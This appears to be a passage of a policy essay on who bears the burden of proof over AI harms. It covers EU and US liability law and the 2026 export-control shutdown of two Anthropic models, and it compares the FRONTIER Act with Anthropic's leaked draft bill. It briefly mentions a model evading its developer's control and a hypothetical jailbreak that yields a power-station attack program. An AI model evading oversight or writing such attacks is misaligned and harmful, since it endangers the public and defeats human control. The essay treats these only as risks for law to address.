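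SB 813 may matter most in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version might have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Dropping the presumption was wise, because injured people would have had to overcome the opinion of an auditor the developer had hired.

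### After an injury in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. Someone who sues under it has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

If a patient's tumour goes unnoticed because a hospital relied on faulty software, the patient first presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the software's maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.

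The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The technology may be so complex that, even after the maker has disclosed its evidence, the patient would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or its link to the injury. In that case, the patient has to show only that the defect or link is likely, and the court must presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, but it now has the burden of doing so. Courts will have to decide how much less than full proof "likely" requires.

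This shifts the burden of proof substantially toward the maker, which holds the records, but it leaves gaps. A maker can disclose only what it has, so the disclosure rule doesn't catch a company that never ran the test. The AI Act's high-risk requirements have also been delayed, and breaching them can't trigger a presumption until they apply. Breaches of other safety rules, such as those for medical devices, can already trigger one.

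The directive also generally lets a maker escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Individual countries may withhold this defence. Where it is available, it could excuse a developer for a new kind of failure that no existing test could detect, which is what people worry about most with frontier models.

### The same patient in an American court

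In an ordinary American negligence claim, the patient would have to show it is more likely than not that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. No general rule lets a court presume either point just because the software is hard to understand. American courts give plaintiffs broad access to a company's documents, often broader than in Europe, but usually only after the claim survives an early motion to dismiss. The patient therefore usually has to describe what the developer did wrong before seeing those documents.

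A frontier developer could lose in court even if its precautions matched those of every rival. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, as most tugs did. The owner still lost, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, already have some legal force, since a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

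American law has rules for defective products that don't require proof of carelessness, but courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim under these rules go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI.

### People scored for a job or a benefit

The European directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it won't help someone who loses a job or a welfare payment because of a bad score. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped some of these people get evidence, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

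Such people have to rely mainly on other law, and discrimination law already has a good way to deal with opaque systems. In 1989 the EU's Court of Justice considered a pay system at the Danish company Danfoss that was too obscure for employees to tell why they earned what they did. The court held that once women showed they earned less on average across a large group of workers, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. European law now applies much the same rule to hiring.

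American law similarly shifts the burden of proof when a hiring test screens out one racial group or sex far more often than another, even unintentionally. If applicants prove the disparity, the employer has to prove that the test is job-related and necessary. This is much better for applicants than having to prove deliberate discrimination.

Getting the statistics is the hard part, because a rejected applicant sees only their own result, while the employer or its supplier has the data on everyone else. Derek Mobley, who said he had been turned down for more than 100 jobs, sued the hiring-software company Workday in 2023. A judge didn't let his age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants until May 2025, and that ruling didn't decide whether the software discriminated.

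Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency helped accuse about 40,000 people of fraud. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. In the meantime, some people had lost wages and tax refunds. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, seven years after the lawsuit began. A trial on a few hundred old cases would almost certainly have exposed an error rate that high before anyone was accused.

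### Whether liability can replace proof before release

Unlike approval, liability doesn't delay useful products, and it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who usually knows most about them. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when the party that creates a risk knows more about it than a regulator does, can pay for the harm, and expects to be sued. The hospital supplier whose assistant drafts medication letters could meet all three conditions. The last condition can fail even when the total harm is quite small, as the case of Michigan's claimants shows, because a person who has just lost an income is badly placed to sue.

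For a catastrophe, the main problem is that the developer couldn't pay for all the damage. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $0.5 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 billion a year would leave society $4 billion a year better off, but it would cost the developer $0.5 billion a year more than it saved in liability. So a developer that considered only its liability would leave the safeguard out, even if courts worked perfectly and every victim sued.

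Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would want to examine the model before covering it. But the developer would then have to convince a private company before release, so this would bring back proof in advance. Insurance also wouldn't cover the largest losses. Kierans and colleagues describe how American law caps liability for nuclear accidents at the insurance available, so an accident could cost more than victims could receive. Congress also requires nuclear operators to have a licence, rather than treating liability as a substitute for one.

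The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in 2024. Courts would award extra damages when a smaller accident showed that the developer had risked a much larger one. In our example, the expected harm that the developer could not pay for is 0.5% of $900 billion, or $4.5 billion a year. If such accidents happened once every two years on average, courts would have to add $9 billion to the damages for each one to cover that harm.

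This approach would make a developer pay for a disaster before it happens and would reward developers who took warnings seriously. But if the accident itself caused $10 million in harm, the extra damages would be 900 times that amount, and the U.S. Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of even ten times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. The trial court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, which nobody could agree on before release. Some catastrophes might come without a smaller accident first.

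Liability is therefore a reasonable substitute for approval when the harms are limited and the injured people can get the evidence, which the new European rules make easier. It can't replace approval for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, and some proposals would weaken liability further in such cases. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Under that bill, the developer with the 50-question test could publish both documents, release the model, and owe the victims nothing if the test was careless but not reckless.

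## Who must prove the case for stopping a model

If the threat of lawsuits doesn't persuade a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, a government may have to order it to. In 2026, after the government had already shut down two models, people in Washington began arguing over what it should have to prove first.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, an executive order from the Trump administration provided for voluntary government reviews of frontier models. A voluntary review puts the burden of proof on no one, because a developer can decline it and release the model anyway. In an essay that month, Amodei welcomed the order but asked for binding rules under which the release of an unsafe model would be "blocked or reversed". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which implies that developers should bear the burden of proof, since an aircraft maker has to show that a new design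 meets the safety rules before it can carry passengers.

On 12 June the government used a much blunter power, an export-control directive that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, wherever that person lived. Officials feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality.

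Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Most Fable 5 users had been without the model for 19 days.

The government disclosed little evidence for imposing the order or for lifting it. When it imposed the order, it cited national security. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that this left many AI and security experts asking what made these two models uniquely risky. When it lifted the order, Commerce referred to its evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means technology reaching people who shouldn't have it. By then Anthropic had agreed to steps that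 would make Fable 5's hacking abilities harder to abuse, but outsiders can't tell whether those steps removed a serious danger or the danger had never been serious.

American export-control law exempts decisions made under it from most of the court review that other agency decisions get. Anthropic therefore got its models back by satisfying the department that had stopped them. In practice, the company carried the burden of proof, with no published standard to meet.

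### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, which reached the U.S. House three weeks later, would replace this ad hoc process with a set procedure. Under section 8, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development and a company's internal use as well as release. An order could be narrow, for example by blocking one group of customers or requiring a particular safeguard.

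The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The disaster itself doesn't have to be imminent. If a model on sale today gives attackers a small but material chance of killing more than 50 people next year, the risk is arguably already present.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary decides in writing that the danger is too urgent for that, the developer gets the chance to fix the problem after the order is issued. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models the developer trains largely on the original model's outputs.

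The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending a company from government work, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read the bill the same way, the standard would be well below "more likely than not".

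The bigger weakness is that the government, which carries the burden of proof, has to convince the same official who issued the order. The Secretary issues the order, runs the hearing or picks the hearing officer who does, and makes the final determination.

A provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if the developer asked for a hearing and that date comes sooner. The Secretary can't issue another one on the same facts. To keep the model off, the Secretary has to make a full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding about the facts at that time. A model could therefore be off for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the final order again.

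These expiry dates are one of the bill's better features. If nobody acts, the model comes back, so the government can't keep it offline just by leaving a temporary order in place. A developer can also apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The order must state what would end it and, if a fix is possible, what the fix is. Anthropic had no comparable protections in June.

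No judge can review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal trial court in Washington can set the final order aside only if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, a judge asks whether the Secretary considered the important evidence and gave a sensible explanation, and may uphold an order that the judge would not have issued. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it. Breaking it could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully breaks it could spend up to ten years in prison.

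Courts can strike down an agency's rules even under deferential review, as they did with EPA's rules on asbestos and methylene chloride. But both of those cases took a year or more, and an emergency order might end before a court reached it. The June shutdown lasted 19 days. If the risk had met the bill's definition, a Secretary could have imposed the same shutdown by provisional order and let it lapse without court review.

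The bill would help with the other half of the June problem by making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an export-control order that was really about such a risk. The government could reply that it was worried about something else, such as foreign spies. The clause would therefore probably lead to arguments about motive, but it would still make an unexplained shutdown harder to repeat.

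### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

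According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department couldn't block a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case of its own, separate from an outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

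| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Default during the dispute | The model is off once the Secretary serves an order | The model stays available until the judge acts |
| Who carries the burden of proof | Commerce at its own hearing, then the developer in court | Commerce |
| How convincing the case must be | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing; in court, an order that isn't arbitrary or unlawful | Enough to persuade a judge who owes Commerce no deference |
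| Harm from blocking the model | Not part of the test | The judge must consider it |
| Other federal powers | Unavailable if the ground is imminent catastrophic risk | Export controls and national security powers remain |

In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies on what ambiguous laws mean, so judges now decide that for themselves. The draft would have them decide facts and forecasts for themselves too. A judge would have to decide, for example, whether a model could break into a power station, probably after hearing experts from both Commerce and the developer.

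### One uncertain case under both bills

Suppose a model has been on sale for a month when security researchers report that they tricked it into writing an attack program. They say the program took over a test copy of the software that runs power stations. The developer's engineers try the program 50 times against a newer version of that software, and it fails every time. Nobody knows how many power companies still use the old version. On this evidence, there is a 40% chance that the attack works on enough real power stations to matter.

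If it does, there is a 10% chance that criminals will use the model to do $10 billion of damage in the 90 days the developer needs to remove the ability. If it doesn't, the model adds no danger. Rival models can't write the program, but they provide most of the model's ordinary benefits, so a 90-day halt would cost users about $250 million.

The expected damage is 40% of 10% of $10 billion, or $400 million, so the government should stop the model. Stopping it would break even if the attack had a 25% chance of working.

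Commerce wins under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination, and the model is taken offline that day. At the hearing, a 40% chance that the attack works is probably enough to support a reasonable belief that the model poses a material risk. The final order should survive in court as long as the written finding adequately addresses the 50 failed attempts.

Under Anthropic's draft, the developer probably wins. The model stays on sale while the two sides prepare their experts. If the judge applies the ordinary civil standard and asks whether the attack is more likely than not to work, a 40% chance isn't enough. The developer can also point to the $250 million cost to users and to its own lost revenue, which the judge has to consider.

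| Chance that the attack works | Expected damage in 90 days | Better decision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $150 million | Leave on sale | Probably stopped | Stays on sale |
| 40% | $400 million | Stop | Stopped | Probably stays on sale |
| 60% | $600 million | Stop | Stopped | Probably stopped |

The two bills lead to opposite errors. In the top row, the Secretary can stop a model that should have stayed on sale, because section 8 doesn't require considering the harm a halt would cause. In the middle row, the draft leaves on sale a model that the government should have stopped.

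The result in the middle row depends on how the judge reads the word "risk". Commerce could argue that it only has to prove there is a risk of disaster, not that the attack works, and that a 4% chance of $10 billion in damage is plainly a risk. A judge who accepted this might rule for Commerce, because it is much easier to be sure that a small risk exists than that the harm will happen. Whoever drafts such a law should specify which of the two Commerce must prove, since this matters as much as who carries the burden.

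Delay adds to the difference. If the danger is spread evenly over the 90 days and the court takes 30 days to rule, a third of the expected damage would come before the ruling, even if Commerce wins. Neither bill would help much once the developer had published the model's weights. For those models, the government would have to act before release, when it has the least evidence.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

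Hashim mainly objects that Anthropic's draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under present law. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI, but it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thinks it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get.

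Calvin also objects that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale. This is a fair criticism, though the omission may matter less than it seems. Commerce's whole case would be about the harm from leaving the model on sale, so a judge could hardly ignore it. But the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress deliberately listed only the harm from blocking. Adding a clause that lists the other harm would fix this.

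Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, criticises where the evidence would come from. The developer could pay its evaluators if the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify their own competence. Bullock expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least need a licence that they could lose.

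Weak evaluators make it harder for Commerce to meet its burden of proof. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, but one that didn't search thoroughly would have nothing to report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, points out that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory may be the government's only source of information from inside it. The government would then have to prove its case to a sceptical judge with evidence from someone the developer had hired. The U.S. Supreme Court could put the burden on the Schaffers partly because they had a right to the school's records and an independent evaluation. Commerce would have no comparable way to make up for knowing less than the developer.

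Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied a few days after the leak. He acknowledged the complaint that the draft put "too high a burden of proof on Commerce". He said the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard", but not one so high that the government never uses the power. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangerous workplaces or chemicals.

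Mowshowitz thinks the comparison helps the other side. Under the federal workplace safety law, the government must go to court over an imminent danger, but it can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. The order can last up to five days, so the government can in effect stop the work before arguing its case. Mowshowitz also considers workplaces a poor model for frontier AI, where some mistakes may be permanent. The chemicals comparison isn't very encouraging either, since EPA seldom managed to restrict anything under the old law.

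Cimino also noted that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. He meant this as reassurance that the government could still act, but it undermines the draft's main attraction. A Commerce Secretary who expected to lose in court could issue another export-control order like the one in June, with no hearing and little explanation. The draft would put a heavy burden on the government in the new procedure but leave in place the old one, which imposes hardly any. On this point, the FRONTIER Act protects developers better than the bill Anthropic wrote.

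### Why the government might deserve a heavy burden

Anthropic had reasons to fear the government. By June, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed. Hashim, though critical, describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch".

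A power to stop models can also do harm without being used. Suppose a company earns $1 billion a month from a model. A 45-day provisional order would cost it $1.5 billion, and no court could hear the ordinary objections during that time. An official who mentioned the possibility might get concessions on something unrelated, such as a military contract or the model's answers about politics. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to act first, but he also takes this risk seriously. Requiring a judge to approve each order makes the threat much less credible.

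Secrecy makes it easier to abuse the power to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer receives the information behind an order and Congress is told within three days, but the Secretary has to publish only final orders, and can redact those. Users who lost a model for 45 days might never learn why. Secrecy favours the developer in most disputes about AI, but here some of the important evidence may be intelligence about who is planning an attack, which only the government has. That is a good reason to make the government show its evidence to a judge, even if nobody else can see it.

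The First Amendment makes American courts very suspicious of prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court let them publish because the government hadn't met its "heavy burden" of justifying the restraint.

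The rules for licensing speech are an even closer parallel to this dispute. In 1965, the U.S. Supreme Court threw out Ronald Freedman's conviction for showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. It held that the censor bears the burden of proving a film unlawful. The censor must also approve the film or go to court within a brief, fixed time, and the court must then decide promptly. Anthropic's draft fits this pattern well, but the FRONTIER Act fits it badly because the developer has to bring the lawsuit, may have to wait 45 days to do so, and then faces a court that defers to the government.

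But it is far from clear that these rules apply to AI models. The best precedent for developers is a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the export licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules before the judges ruled again. The argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, since nobody can read ideas in billions of numbers. An order that stops a model from breaking into computers also looks more like a limit on conduct than on speech. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that early stage.

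Even where speech is clearly involved, courts may accept less proof when the stakes are high enough. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He doubted that the article would let anyone build one, but he thought that wrongly allowing it could open the way to nuclear annihilation, a far worse mistake than seriously infringing First Amendment rights by wrongly stopping it. He was in effect applying the B/(B + L) rule. Six months later a newspaper printed much of the same information and the government dropped the case, so the restraint achieved very little. A government that blocks one model while rivals offer the same ability should expect a similar result.

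The prior-restraint cases strongly support a prompt, independent decision with the burden of proof on the government. They offer weaker support for leaving the model on sale in the meantime, because the Freedman decision allowed a short restraint before the court ruled, as long as it only preserved the status quo. That means keeping back a model nobody has released, but arguably leaving one available if millions of people already use it. The government would then need a better reason to switch it off.

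Mowshowitz suggests combining the two approaches by giving the government a formal power to take a model down at once and the company a quick challenge in court. In the power-station case, the government could stop the model on the first day but would have to persuade a judge within a week or two. This would meet most of the objections to both bills, because a mistaken halt would be short and a threat would carry less weight if the company could soon go before a judge. The judge would still need a standard lower than "more likely than not", or the government would wrongly lose the 40% case two weeks later.

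### Since the leak

Anthropic's position has changed several times. In its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic called for power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", a much lower bar than an imminent risk. It wanted that power to go beyond existing law and the proposals then before Congress. In October, a spokesperson told Politico that the leaked draft represented the framework and that Congress should act on it. Cimino then promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported as a response to the criticism. Cimino offered only to continue discussing the court procedure.

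In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The embedded evaluators could matter most for the burden of proof, because with an employee's access they could give Commerce evidence it would otherwise struggle to get. Even a demanding standard would then be easier to meet.

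On 7 December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the leaked text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, and he described the result as something short of a formal bill. The draft is therefore a poor guide to what Amodei wants, though still a useful guide to what Anthropic's lobbyists thought they could reasonably ask for.

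Congress has moved more slowly. The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors when Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, he also wanted new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Because Congress has not passed the bill, Commerce can still use the export-control power it used in June. A developer stopped that way would again have to convince the same department that had stopped it.
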